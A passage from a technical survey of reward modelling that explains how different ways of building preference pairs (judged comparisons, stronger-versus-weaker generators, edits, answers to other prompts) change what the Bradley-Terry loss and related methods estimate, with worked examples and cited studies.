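The best-of-*N* paper by Pukdee and colleagues lists the main ways to build preference data. The most common is to sample several responses from one model and have a person, a reward model or a language model pick the preferred and dispreferred ones. The InstructGPT rankings are an example. The judge sees the responses side by side, so the chosen and rejected responses are coupled. The target, where one exists, is the judge's latent score.

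In other datasets, an answer's source determines whether it is labeled chosen or rejected. The chosen answer comes from a more capable model and the rejected one from a weaker model, or a single model writes both under different instructions. If the two generators run separately, the draws are independent given the prompt, and the target is the log ratio of the chosen-answer generator's probabilities to the rejected-answer generator's. Nobody has expressed a preference in such data. A response scores high because the first generator is more likely than the second to produce it, whatever the reason. Pairs built from separate thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, like the engineer's, also fall into this category. Filtering can make the draws dependent, for example if a developer keeps only pairs where a judge agrees that the stronger model's answer is better.

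Pairs of a draft and its edited version fit neither description. Pan and colleagues list rewriting by annotators as a common technique and mention a method that makes the chosen response by polishing the current model's output. Pukdee and colleagues give edited pairs as their example of a strong violation of independence and warn that the Bradley-Terry model may be wrong for such pairs.

Edits cause trouble because they usually run in one direction and each draft is paired only with its own revision. Coupling alone can't be the cause, since the judge's pairs are coupled too. Suppose an editor trims *b*, which is accurate but padded, into *a*, and corrects *c*, which is wrong, into *a*. In the training data, *a* is then always preferred to both *b* and *c*, so the loss keeps falling as both gaps grow and there is no finite target. The data contain no comparison of *b* with *c*. If the three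 scores start equal and ordinary gradient descent adjusts them freely, *b* ends up about 0.5 below *c*, because the pool contains more padded drafts than wrong ones and training pushes *b* down more often. The accurate answer *b* therefore scores lowest, even though no judge ever preferred the wrong answer to it.

Edited pairs can still be useful for training a real network, as Li and colleagues found with edited captions. Everything the draft and the revision share cancels in the difference of scores, so training concentrates on what the editor changed.

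### When no scores fit

Real judges need not satisfy the cycle condition, and developers fit the Bradley-Terry model anyway. Pukdee and colleagues work out what they get. Group the training pairs by which two responses they contain, and let $w(y,y')$ be the share of all pairs that contain $y$ and $y'$, in either order. The average loss is then

$$\text{constant} + \sum_{\{y,y'\}} w(y,y')\;\mathrm{KL}\Big(\omega(y\succ y')\,\Big\|\,\sigma\big(r(y)-r(y')\big)\Big),$$

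where the KL divergence is between two coin flips, one with the true probability that $y$ wins and one with the model's. The derivation takes one step. Within a group, the average loss is the cross-entropy of the two coins, which equals the entropy of the true coin, a constant, plus the divergence.

Training therefore finds the scores whose predicted preferences are closest to the true ones on average, with frequent comparisons weighted more heavily. Statisticians call this a projection. If some set of scores fits perfectly, every divergence can be zero and the weights $w$ don't matter. Otherwise, reducing the error on one pair can mean increasing it on another, and the best compromise depends on $w$.

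Where the slope of the loss is zero, the fitted model predicts as many wins for each response as the data contain, even when it gets individual pairs wrong. This equality is a useful check on the fit.

The totals also explain how the fit can contradict a majority preference. Xing gives an example with three items, retold here with the running responses. A hurried judge prefers *a* to *b* 60% of the time, and *a* to *c* also only 60% of the time, because two short answers look similarly plausible at a glance. The judge prefers *b* to *c* 88% of the time, say because the extra detail in *b* exposes the error in *c*. The majority is correct for every pair. But if the three pairs are compared equally often, *b* wins 64% of its comparisons and *a* wins 60%, so the fitted model scores *b* above *a*. Comparing *a* with *b* more than about 1.4 times as often as the other pairs would put *a* back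 above *b*, with no change in the judge's behaviour.

In Xing's account, this happens because judges have limited attention. A nearly even split can mean that two responses are about equally good, or that one is much worse in a way that takes work to notice. The Bradley-Terry loss treats both as a small gap in reward. Xing shows that many combinations of reward and attention produce exactly the same choice probabilities, so more labels of the same kind don't help tell these cases apart.

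Xing tested the condition on 15,001 Chatbot Arena votes covering 74 pairs of models. The part of the log-odds that runs in cycles, which no scores can represent, made up 4.2% of the total variation. Chance alone would produce 2.5% on average, and 4.2% or more with probability 0.008. However, the votes compare whole models rather than individual responses, and they pool many prompts and voters, which can create cycles even when every voter is attentive. The evidence for cycles is also weaker when ties count as half a win for each side. The misfit was only 0.0034 bits per comparison, so the Bradley-Terry model is a close approximation for ranking chatbots, though not an exact one.

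A model that is too simple has the same effect as an inconsistent judge. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, derive the same weighted projection for DPO and give an example in which the judge follows Bradley-Terry perfectly. Three responses have true rewards of 1, 2 and 0, but the policy has only one parameter, $t$, and near its starting point it can express only rewards of the form $(t, -t, 0)$. If nearly all the comparisons are between the first and third responses, the fit makes $t$ positive to rank that pair correctly, which puts the second response last even though it has the highest true reward. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, $t$ settles at about −0.43 and the second response comes first.

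Pukdee and colleagues checked the projection result in a simulation. They gave 16 items true scores between −1 and 1 and generated pairs that a Bradley-Terry model fits exactly. They then made a second version by adding a rock-paper-scissors component. In a cycle of three items, each got some extra wins over the next one and correspondingly fewer over the one before. This leaves every item's total wins unchanged, so the projection is still the original scores, but the preferences no longer fit any scores. A small network trained on each version, with these results over five runs:

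| Version | Training pairs | Error in the scores | Error in the preference probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry fits | 128 | 0.24 | 6.9 points |
| Bradley-Terry fits | 131,072 | 0.10 | 2.8 points |
| Rock-paper-scissors added | 128 | 0.25 | 10.2 points |
| Rock-paper-scissors added | 131,072 | 0.07 | 6.6 points |

The scores approached the projection equally well in both versions, as the theorem predicts; the difference between 0.10 and 0.07 is within the noise. But the error in the probabilities was 3 to 4.5 points higher in the second version at every sample size, from 128 pairs to 131,072. Checking only how stable the scores had become would therefore not reveal that the model was wrong about the preferences.

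The simulation confirms the mathematics under conditions that guarantee a known answer. It provides no evidence of how far human preferences depart from the Bradley-Terry model. The amount of data needed to estimate the scores depends on the sizes of the gaps between them and on how well the comparisons link the responses.

### The annotator's implicit distribution

Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, start from the annotator instead of the data. They suppose that an annotator has an implicit preference distribution $p^*$ over responses, and prefers $y$ to $y'$ with probability

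$$\frac{p^*(y)}{p^*(y)+p^*(y')}.$$

Psychologists call this the Luce choice rule. It is the Bradley-Terry formula with strengths that add up to 1, so the target of training is $\log p^*$ plus a constant. The judge in the running example has strengths of 4, 1.5 and 0.25, which become 0.70, 0.26 and 0.04 when divided by their sum. Dumoulin and colleagues trained a small network on 32,768 comparisons from a simulated annotator whose preferences had two peaks along a line, and the network recovered both peaks.

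When the judge follows Bradley-Terry, this reading and the density-ratio reading give the same reward up to a constant. The converse construction above shows why. If the rejected responses are uniform over all possible responses, the chosen ones follow $p^*$. With any other distribution of rejected responses, the chosen ones follow $p_-$ times $p^*$, rescaled to add up to 1, and the log ratio cancels $p_-$. The padded answer *b* makes up 58% of the approved responses but has a probability of only 26% under $p^*$, because the pool contains so much padding.

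So $p^*$ describes what the annotator would pick if every possible text were equally available, which has a strange consequence for language. Dumoulin and colleagues simulated an annotator whose implicit distribution was a language model trained only on sentences of 30 to 50 tokens. Under the Luce rule, this annotator preferred sentences of at most 20 tokens to sentences of 30 or more about 97% of the time. A text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities and shrinks as the text gets longer, so a distribution that almost never generates short sentences can still give each one a higher probability than a typical long one. Dumoulin and colleagues find this preference for short sentences unrealistic for people and suggest a rule that corrects for length.

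The two readings differ when there is no annotator. If the pairs come from a strong and a weak generator, the density ratio still has a plain meaning, but $p^*$ is just that ratio rescaled to sum to 1 and doesn't represent anyone's preferences. When no scores fit, the two readings agree again, because Dumoulin and colleagues write the loss as the same weighted average of KL divergences.

The paper also covers the case where the annotator and the trained model follow different rules. If the annotator follows the Luce rule but a developer trains with DPO, the resulting policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,p^*(y)^{1/\beta}$. In the running example, with the original pool as the reference policy and $\beta=1$, this policy produces *a* 49% of the time and *b* 46%, compared with 70% and 26% under $p^*$. If the annotator had been judging improvements over the reference policy, DPO would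 have recovered the annotator's distribution exactly. The same choices fit both assumptions about the annotator, so we can't tell from the comparisons which one is true.

This mismatch may be harmless, since developers often want to stay near the reference policy. A worse mismatch arises when the model assumes a single annotator but the data come from two with opposite tastes. In a toy example, one annotator likes iced coffee, the other likes hot coffee, and the trained model produces lukewarm coffee, which neither likes. Dumoulin and colleagues repeated the experiment with sentences, mixing choices from two simulated annotators, one who preferred short sentences and one who preferred long ones. The adapted model wrote medium-length sentences much more often than either annotator's own language model did.

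## Scores as win rates against the comparison pool

Even when no scores fit the preferences, a trained Bradley-Terry model predicts the right number of wins for each response. Dividing that number by the number of comparisons gives a quantity that requires no assumption about hidden strengths. The *win rate* of a response is the chance that a judge prefers it to a random draw from the pool for the same prompt:

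$$W(y) = \sum_{y'} p_{\text{pool}}(y')\,\omega(y\succ y'), \quad\text{with } \omega(y\succ y)=\tfrac12,$$

so that a response ties with an exact copy of itself. Voting theorists know this quantity as the *Borda score*, after Jean-Charles de Borda, who in the 18th century proposed ranking candidates by how many rivals each voter places below them. The average win rate over the pool is always 1/2, because every comparison has one winner and one loser.

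The judge in the running example has strengths of 4, 1.5 and 0.25 for *a*, *b* and *c*, and prefers *a* to *b* 73% of the time and *a* to *c* 94% of the time. Against the original pool, *a* has a win rate of 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.727 + 0.3 × 0.941 = 0.746. The same sum gives 0.562 for *b* and 0.233 for *c*.

### Classifiers trained on wins and losses

Sun and colleagues propose an alternative to the Bradley-Terry loss that splits each pair into two separate training examples. The chosen response is labeled 1 and the rejected response 0, and a classifier learns to predict the label from one response at a time. The classifier's log-odds serve as the reward. The method works with any off-the-shelf classifier, including decision trees.

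If both responses in a pair are independent draws from the pool, a given $y$ is the chosen one with probability $2\,p_{\text{pool}}(y)\,W(y)$. The factor of 2 is there because $y$ can be either of the two draws. It is the rejected one with probability $2\,p_{\text{pool}}(y)\,(1-W(y))$. Half the examples are positives, so the base-rate term is zero and the target is

$$\log\frac{p_+(y)}{p_-(y)} = \log\frac{W(y)}{1-W(y)}.$$

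The pool's probability for $y$ cancels, as it did for approvals. But unlike the chance that a rater approves a response, the win rate depends on what else is in the pool.

| Response | Judge's latent score | Win rate, original pool | Its log-odds | Win rate, less padded pool | Its log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 1.39 | 0.746 | 1.08 | 0.655 | 0.64 |
| *b* | 0.41 | 0.562 | 0.25 | 0.471 | −0.12 |
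| *c* | −1.39 | 0.233 | −1.19 | 0.200 | −1.39 |

The gap between *a* and *b* is 0.83 with the original pool and 0.76 with the less padded one, while the latent gap is 0.98. The previous section's log ratios gave different gaps because they excluded identical pairs. Counting those pairs as ties is closer to real data. Texts rarely repeat word for word, but a pool full of short, accurate answers will often pair two of them, giving the judge little reason to prefer either.

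If the judge follows Bradley-Terry, the classifier's gaps are never larger than the latent ones. Raising a response's latent score slightly raises its win rate by the average of $\sigma(1-\sigma)$ over its opponents, where $\sigma$ is the chance of beating each one. That average equals $W(1-W)$ minus the variance of $\sigma$. Dividing by $W(1-W)$ converts the change into log-odds, so each unit of latent score becomes

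$$1-\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\sigma)}{W(1-W)}$$

units of the classifier's score. The more the opponents differ in strength, the more the classifier compresses the gaps. With $\beta=1$, the best policy would multiply the odds of *a* against *b* by 2.3 instead of 2.67.

A higher latent score always means a higher win rate, so both rank the responses in the same order. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to get this order right. They also prove that the classifier's score is at least the latent score minus a constant, but that bound alone would not guarantee the right order.

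The classifier's scores also can't be shifted by an arbitrary constant for each prompt, since a score of 0 means that the response wins half its comparisons. But those comparisons are with other answers to the same prompt, so a mediocre answer can score well if the others are poor.

Sun and colleagues compared the two losses in more than 12,000 runs, with six language models and two datasets. They used published reward models to simulate the human judges, adding noise that made between 5% and 38% of the labels wrong. To test a trained reward model, they generated 500 responses to each prompt, kept the one it scored highest, and checked how the simulated judge rated that response. The classifiers did better overall, and their performance fell less as the labels got noisier, but the Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than about 10% of the labels were wrong.

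The simulated judges follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, so the classifiers' advantage must come from how the two losses behave with limited data, not from a more realistic assumption about preferences. Picking the best of 500 depends only on the order of the scores, so the test could not detect compressed gaps between them. Meta's similar classifier did slightly worse than its Bradley-Terry model, but the classifier had only half the responses to learn from.

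### When raters disagree

With one consistent judge, the Bradley-Terry loss recovers the latent scores regardless of the comparison pool. But preference data usually come from many people, who often disagree. Now let $\omega(y\succ y')$ be the chance that a randomly chosen rater prefers $y$ to $y'$. Even if every rater follows Bradley-Terry, $\omega$ generally doesn't, because it averages over raters, and training finds only the closest Bradley-Terry fit.

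That fit ranks responses by win rate. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved this for RLHF with uniformly random pairs. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a version for any pool and traces its central equation to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournaments.

The proof starts from the equality of predicted and actual wins at the minimum of the loss. If both responses in a pair are independent draws from the pool and each response can have any score, this equality becomes

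$$W(y)=\sum_{z} p_{\text{pool}}(z)\,\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big).$$

The right side depends on $y$ only through its score, and it increases with that score. A response with a higher win rate must therefore have a higher score.

The proof needs a finite minimum, which doesn't exist if, for example, some response wins every comparison. Siththaranjan and colleagues add a small penalty on large scores to guarantee one. The proof also needs independent draws, so that all responses face the same mix of opponents.

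Suppose 60% of raters rank three responses in the order A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, C, A. A majority prefers A to B and A to C. With a uniform pool, A has a win rate of (0.5 + 0.6 + 0.6)/3, or 0.567. B loses to A 60% of the time but always beats C, so its win rate is (0.4 + 0.5 + 1)/3, or 0.633. The trained model scores B about 0.3 higher than A and predicts that 58% of raters prefer B to A, although 60% prefer A to B.

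If the pool instead contains 45% A, 45% B and 10% C, the win rates are 0.555 for A and 0.505 for B, and A scores higher. The difference between the win rates of A and B is

$$W(A)-W(B) = 0.1-0.5\,p_{\text{pool}}(C),$$

so A leads whenever C makes up less than a fifth of the pool.

Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, tested a population with this structure. Of their simulated raters, 60% ranked the colours blue, red, green, and 40% ranked them red, green, blue. They generated 2,048 comparisons and trained a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, with ordinary RLHF. It answered "red" almost every time. When they removed green from the options, it answered "blue" almost every time. The experiment is artificial, with one prompt and three one-word answers, but it shows that the reversal also appears in the trained policy.

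C affects whether A or B scores higher because some raters place it between them and others don't. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, for raters with fixed rankings, a response's win rate is its percentile (the share of the pool a rater places below it), averaged over raters. With a uniform pool, A and B are a third of the pool apart for the 60% who rank A first, and two thirds apart for the 40% who put C between them. Each minority rater's preference therefore counts twice as much, and B scores higher. When C is only 10% of the pool, the distances are 45% and 55%, and A scores higher. In effect, win rates measure how strongly a rater prefers one response to another by the share of the pool ranked between them.

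This also gives raters a reason to lie. With the uniform pool, if the 60% who favour A claimed to prefer C to B, B's win rate would fall from 0.633 to 0.433 and A would come first. This is a long-known weakness of Borda's rule, and Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that RLHF shares it.

Comparisons can conflict even when the same person makes them. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term *hidden context* for anything that influences a judgement but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the instructions the rater received. They studied a public dataset in which half the comparisons reward helpfulness and the other half harmlessness. They then tested reward models on pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into producing harmful content. A model trained only on the harmlessness half scored the harmful answer higher for 4% of the prompts, one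 trained only on the helpfulness half for 52%, and one trained on both halves for 25%.

To fix this, they predict a distribution of scores for each response and rank responses by a low percentile of that distribution, which penalises responses that do badly under one of the two instructions. The best version cut the 25% to 13%, while accuracy at judging helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%. These figures describe the reward models' preferences, not the behaviour of chatbots trained on them.

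Another way to avoid the reversal is to ask several raters about each pair and keep only the majority's choice. In the example with A, B and C, A would then win every comparison and score highest with any pool. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers take majority votes this way, and that training then ranks responses by the number of majority contests they win, a method known as the Copeland rule. The drawback is that a 51% majority and a unanimous one are recorded identically.

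*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites work by Xiao and colleagues showing that RLHF respects pairwise majorities if a single evaluator labels each comparison. This seems to contradict the win-rate result, but the two are compatible if "majority" refers to the recorded labels. With one label per pair, that label is the majority, and a response that wins all its comparisons also has the highest win rate. But if 40% of raters disagree with the population's majority, a single label will differ from that majority 40% of the time.

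Reversals like this one occur only when the combined preferences depart far enough from Bradley-Terry. Xing found only a small departure in votes on whole chatbots, and no one knows how often real reward models contain such reversals.

### Near-duplicate responses

Language models tend to produce the same answer in many wordings, so an answer's share of the pool partly reflects how many ways the model can phrase it. Suppose a pool of 20 texts has nine versions of answer A, nine of B and two of C. A scores higher than B. Adding three more rewordings of C raises its share to 5 in 23, and B then scores higher than A, although the raters' preferences haven't changed and the pool contains no new answer.

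Voting theorists call such near-duplicate candidates *clones*. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) define a training method as robust to clones if the change in scores from adding a response can be made arbitrarily small by choosing one close enough to an existing response. They prove that the standard Bradley-Terry fit is not robust to clones.

Their remedy weights each response by how different it is from the rest. An embedding model turns each response into a point in a space where similar texts lie close together. The weight $w(y)$ is the share of that space that lies nearer to $y$ than to any other response in the dataset, and the loss on each pair is multiplied by $w(y)\,w(y')$. In their illustration, responses at three corners of a square have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a clone next to the third response cuts that response's weight to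 0.025 and gives the clone 0.395, while the other two weights barely change, to 0.34 and 0.24.

Scores then follow a weighted win rate,

$$W_w(y) = \sum_{y'} w(y')\,\omega(y\succ y'),$$

so in effect the method replaces the accidental pool with one spread evenly over the embedding space.

Procaccia and colleagues tried this on the prompt "Describe Paris". GPT-4o mini wrote the descriptions and also simulated three types of annotators, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With the standard loss, adding clones changed the highest-scoring topic from romance to art. With the weighted loss, the average scores hardly changed. They chose this example to show the problem and draw no conclusion about how common it is.

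To compute the weights, someone must choose an embedding, a distance measure and the boundaries of the space. Halpern and colleagues observe that the guarantee holds only relative to those choices. An embedding might place a correct answer and a subtly wrong one close together, and the method would then treat them as near-copies. Procaccia and colleagues used a unit cube as the space, most of which corresponds to no text, although other choices gave similar results. The proof also assumes enough comparisons of every pair, which typical preference data lack. Procaccia and colleagues suggest grouping similar responses first, but this also depends on a judgement of similarity.

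### How much average welfare can be lost

An answer's win rate can be a very poor guide to its average benefit to users. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a chatbot that advises students on paying for college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. Answers that mention the grants lose most comparisons, so training discourages them. This is slightly more convenient for most users but deprives low-income students of information that could decide whether they can afford to study.

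Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how bad this can get. They assume each user gets a benefit between 0 and 1 from each response and prefers $x$ to $y$ with probability $\sigma(k(u(x)-u(y)))$, where $u(x)$ is the user's benefit from $x$ and $k$ sets how reliably users pick the response that benefits them more. A method's *distortion* is the highest achievable average benefit divided by the average benefit the method delivers, for the population that makes this ratio largest.

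They prove that when each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$D(k)=\frac{k}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-k}}{1-e^{-k}}$$

when there are many possible responses, even with unlimited users. Choosing the response with the highest win rate has a distortion of at most $D(k)^2$. At $k=5$, users pick a perfect response over a useless one 99.3% of the time, and the two numbers are 2.5 and 6.4. In the worst case, then, every method delivers at most about 39% of the best average benefit, and choosing by win rate always delivers at least about 16%. For large $k$, the distortion of the win-rate rule grows at least as fast as $k$, about twice the unavoidable minimum. Methods that train a policy to win comparisons directly can reach the minimum.

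Some loss is unavoidable because a user who cares a lot still casts only one vote. Suppose, with $k=5$, that 2.5% of users get a benefit of 1 from one special response and 0 from any other, while everyone else gets 0 from the special response and 0.01 from any other. The minority almost always votes for the special response, and the majority votes against it only slightly more than half the time. These effects cancel, so every pair of responses splits the vote about evenly. The special response has 2.5 times the average benefit of the others, but we can't identify it from the comparisons.

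These bounds apply when the policy is free to choose any response. When a KL penalty or limit keeps it near a reference policy, Gölz and colleagues show that the loss from RLHF can grow exponentially with $k$ if the pool differs from the reference policy. Suppose the pool consists almost entirely of a response Z that nearly everyone finds perfect. Response X gives nearly everyone a benefit of 0.1, and response Y is perfect for two users in 10,000 and useless for the rest. With $k=10$, X beats Z about 22 times in 100,000 and Y about 25 times, so Y gets the higher score. If the reference policy hardly ever produces Z, the choice is effectively between X and Y, and training favours Y, even though its average benefit is one five-hundredth of X's.

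The example is extreme, since X and Y must each make up less than about one in 20,000 responses in the pool. But it illustrates a real risk of using a reward model trained on other models' responses, as the Amazon team did. The scores of the responses a policy can produce may depend mainly on how often they beat responses it never produces. Gölz and colleagues leave open whether losses this large can occur when the pool matches the reference policy.

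### A compromise rule with an accidental list of candidates

Ranking by win rate has defenders. Halpern and colleagues say it favours broad acceptability over the intense support of a narrow majority. In the example with A, B and C, B is everyone's first or second choice, while 40% of raters put A last, so a committee might reasonably settle on B. The rule also limits the influence of people with extreme views. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that this could be an advantage, even though it hurts the low-income students in their example. If every rater prefers one response to another, the rule never ranks the preferred one lower. Critics say it favours bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike.

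Real reward models only partly share these merits. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) points out that a reward that is linear in fixed features can't always reproduce the Borda ranking. The paper also describes cases where such a reward reverses a unanimous preference, because the same few weights have to fit many other comparisons.

The harder objection is that the choice between A and B depends on whether a language model produced C 19% or 21% of the time. People can disagree about which is the better compromise, but that dependence is difficult to defend. In an election, a nomination procedure fixes the candidates before anyone votes, and voters can dispute it. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) cites the observation that RLHF has no such fixed list, because there are vastly many possible outputs and the model producing them changes as developers collect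 data. Engineers choose the model, sampling settings and filters to get useful training data at a reasonable cost, but those choices also determine which alternatives are in the pool and how much weight each gets.

A pool drawn from the current policy is a better baseline than most, because a win rate against it measures improvement over what users would otherwise get. But as training changes the policy, the win rate stops measuring this unless developers collect new comparisons.

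## How the source of rejected examples changes the reward

In many training sets, the preferred and rejected responses don't come from a common pool. A developer who already has good responses can get bad ones without asking anyone to judge them, by sampling a weaker model, taking the answer to another prompt, corrupting a good answer, or reusing outputs from an older policy. The reward model's target is still the log density ratio of preferred to rejected responses, but that ratio now reflects differences in origin as well as quality.

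Suppose the positives are approved draws from the pool and the negatives come from another source with distribution $q$. Multiplying and dividing by the pool's probability splits the target in two:

$$\log\frac{p_+(y)}{q(y)} = \log\frac{A(y)}{\rho} + \log\frac{p_{\text{pool}}(y)}{q(y)}.$$

The first term depends on the raters. The second compares two generators, and the raters' opinions have no effect on it. In the running example, take first a weak model that produces *a*, *b* and *c* with probabilities 0.05, 0.15 and 0.80, and then a terse model with probabilities 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. (Rounding explains a small mismatch in one sum.)

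| Response | Approval term | Source term, weak model | Score | Source term, terse model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a*, accurate and short | 0.43 | 1.39 | 1.82 | −1.10 | −0.67 |
| *b*, accurate and padded | 0.14 | 1.20 | 1.35 | 1.61 | 1.75 |
| *c*, wrong | −0.96 | −0.98 | −1.94 | 0.00 | −0.96 |

With the weak model's outputs as negatives, the reward still ranks *a*, *b* and *c* in the right order, because the weak model's main fault is being wrong, which raters also dislike. But the gaps differ from those with disapproved draws as negatives. *a*'s lead over *b* shrinks from 0.98 to 0.47, and *b*'s lead over *c* grows from 1.79 to 3.28.

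When the rejected examples come from the terse model, the padded answer scores highest by a wide margin, and the best answer scores only slightly above the wrong one. Yet the terse model is better than the pool. It is wrong equally often but writes the best answer three times as often, so raters would approve 60% of its outputs, compared with 52% for the pool. Its outputs are negatives only because the developer labelled them that way, and they differ from the pool in being short.

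A weak model isn't automatically a safe source of negatives either. The reward ranks *a* above *b* only if the source produces *a* less than about 0.53 times as often as *b*. If a weak model is wrong 80% of the time but divides its correct answers equally between short and padded ones, a reward trained on its negatives would score the padded answer higher.

Using old outputs as negatives can distort the reward in a similar way. Suppose a developer has trained the policy to pad less, so that it now produces *a*, *b* and *c* with probabilities 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. The developer collects approved responses from this new policy and uses the old pool's outputs as negatives. The scores are 1.39 for *a*, −1.61 for *b* and −1.10 for *c*. Raters approve the accurate, padded answer three times as often as the wrong one, but it scores lower because the new policy rarely writes it and the old one often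 did.

Collecting more data doesn't fix these errors, since they are in the target itself. They can also be much larger in real text. The approval term spans only 1.39 in this example, whereas the source term can easily reach 20 for a 200-token answer.

### Answers to other prompts

Perhaps the cheapest negatives are good answers to the wrong question. Training processes prompts in batches, so the answers to the other prompts in a batch are already at hand. Such a negative is a draw from the answers to all prompts taken together, $p(y)$, and the target, up to a prompt offset, is

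$$\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p(y)} = \log\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}.$$

This quantity is the *pointwise mutual information* (PMI) of prompt and response. It is zero if the two are independent and positive if they occur together more often than they would by chance. Church and Hanks introduced it to language processing as a measure of association between words. Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, later found that the ideal word2vec score is the PMI minus $\log k$, where $k$ is the number of random words per real neighbour.

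The original word2vec instead draws its random words in proportion to their frequency raised to the power 3/4, as Ma and Collins describe, so common words are rarer among the negatives than in the text. This adds a quarter of the logarithm of the word's frequency to the target, so a word 10,000 times as common as another gets 2.3 extra. Levy and Goldberg report that this sampling does somewhat better on some tests of word meaning.

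PMI is flawed as a reward because it can give answers the same score even when raters approve some more often than others. Suppose the question in the running example is one of a thousand equally common prompts, and *a*, *b* and *c* never occur as answers to any other. Each is then a thousand times more probable after this question than overall, so all three score log 1000, or 6.9. An answer like "I'm not sure", if it is equally likely after every prompt, scores 0.

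Li and colleagues give a more general version. Suppose each response has a topic and is either correct or incorrect, and the prompt determines which topics are likely, but the share of correct responses is always the same. That share then appears in both $p(y\mid x)$ and $p(y)$ and cancels, so only the topic affects the score.

The cancellation fails when correctness depends on the prompt. In a corpus of mostly correct solutions, "The answer is 12" will appear more often after problems whose answer is 12 than after other problems. PMI can therefore reward some kinds of correctness, but not a quality like clarity that is equally desirable for every prompt.

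This may be why mismatched text works as well as it does in mathematics. In *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) split each passage from a set of mathematical web pages into a beginning and a continuation, then trained reward models to score the real continuation above the others in the batch. The training used no labels and only 11 million tokens of text. On RewardBench 2, which tests whether a reward model prefers the better of several responses, average accuracy rose by up to 7.7 points over the same network before training, and accuracy on the mathematical part rose by up to 16.1. Accuracy on safety questions also rose, by 5.4 points in their main ablation run, although the training text was about mathematics.

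Using the reward to train policies produced smaller gains. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model went from 26.8% to 42.0% on a test of competition mathematics. But it reached 39.9% in a control run where the untrained reward network supplied the reward, so most of the improvement didn't come from what the reward model had learned. Across two policies and two tests, scores were 0.7 to 2.1 points higher with the trained reward than with the control.

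With image captions, mismatched negatives alone did more harm than good, as described earlier. They also did not help when Li and colleagues trained reward models for generated images. A model trained with negatives from unrelated prompts agreed with the benchmark's judgements 52.7% of the time, slightly below the 53.2% achieved by always guessing the more common label. Agreement was 56.0% when the negatives were made by changing one detail of the prompt.

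### Edited copies of a good answer

An edited copy has the same prompt and author as the original, so neither can affect the difference between their scores. Li and colleagues' main edit changes a colour, number, size or position in a human-written caption. Other edits reorder the caption's sentences or replace its ending with that of another caption.

Their example with topics and correctness shows what an edit adds. Suppose a fraction $\eta$ of the original captions are correct, and the edit turns a correct caption into an incorrect one and vice versa, without changing the topic. Training always treats the original as the chosen response, so the correct version wins a fraction $\eta$ of the comparisons, and the gap settles at

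$$s(\text{correct}) - s(\text{incorrect}) = \log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}.$$

If 90% of captions are correct, the gap is 2.20, compared with 0 under PMI. The gap is positive as long as the originals are correct more than half the time. Real edits don't fit this calculation exactly, because changing a wrong colour in a caption will usually give another wrong colour.

Li and colleagues train a linear layer that takes as input the internal vectors of an unchanged vision-language model, Qwen3-VL, averaged over the caption's tokens. They read the vectors several layers below the top, which was 5.8 points more accurate than using the last layer with the 4-billion-parameter model. Choosing this depth with a labelled benchmark is the only step in the basic method that uses human preferences. With the 32-billion-parameter model, the method scored 72.4% on another benchmark, VL-RewardBench, compared with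 65.8% for GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 model.

The loss compares every original in a batch of eight with every edited caption in the batch, making 64 comparisons. In 56 of them, the two captions belong to different images, so the draws are independent and the ideal score is the log density ratio described earlier. These comparisons also put the scores for all images on a common scale.

The remaining eight comparisons, 12.5% of the total, pair a caption with its own edit. The two are not independent draws, so the density-ratio result doesn't cover these comparisons. In a small example from Li and colleagues, the original is one of two responses, with probabilities 80% and 20%, and the edit is always the other one. The independent comparisons alone would put the reward gap between the two responses at log 16, or 2.77, but including the own-edit comparisons lowers it to log 11, or 2.40. The density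 ratio therefore only approximates this reward, even before considering the limits of a linear layer.

Of the two models that Li and colleagues trained on different edits, one was 6.4 points better at judging hallucinations but 6.6 points worse at judging reasoning. They scored 59.7% and 60.3% on the benchmark used to choose the layer, so someone choosing between them by that benchmark would not see either difference.

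It is less clear which property of the edits caused this. Li and colleagues sorted the edits with CLIP, which processes only the first 77 tokens, and in 43% of the pairs the edit came after that point. The edits that CLIP missed came from this group, so the two models may differ partly because one was trained on edits near the beginning of captions and the other on edits near the end.

Lee, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, combine PMI with wrong answers to score the individual steps of a mathematical solution. For a question $q$, a step $s$, the correct answer $A$ and wrong answers $\tilde A_1,\dots,\tilde A_M$, the reward is

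$$\log\frac{p(A\mid q,s)}{p(A\mid q)} - \frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\log\frac{p(\tilde A_m\mid q,s)}{p(\tilde A_m\mid q)}.$$

The first term is the PMI of the step and the correct answer, as a language model estimates it. A step like "so the final answer is" might make every number more likely, right or wrong, and the second term removes that effect. Lee and colleagues use four wrong answers from the model. If the model keeps answering correctly, they make wrong answers by editing the correct one, for example by flipping a sign.

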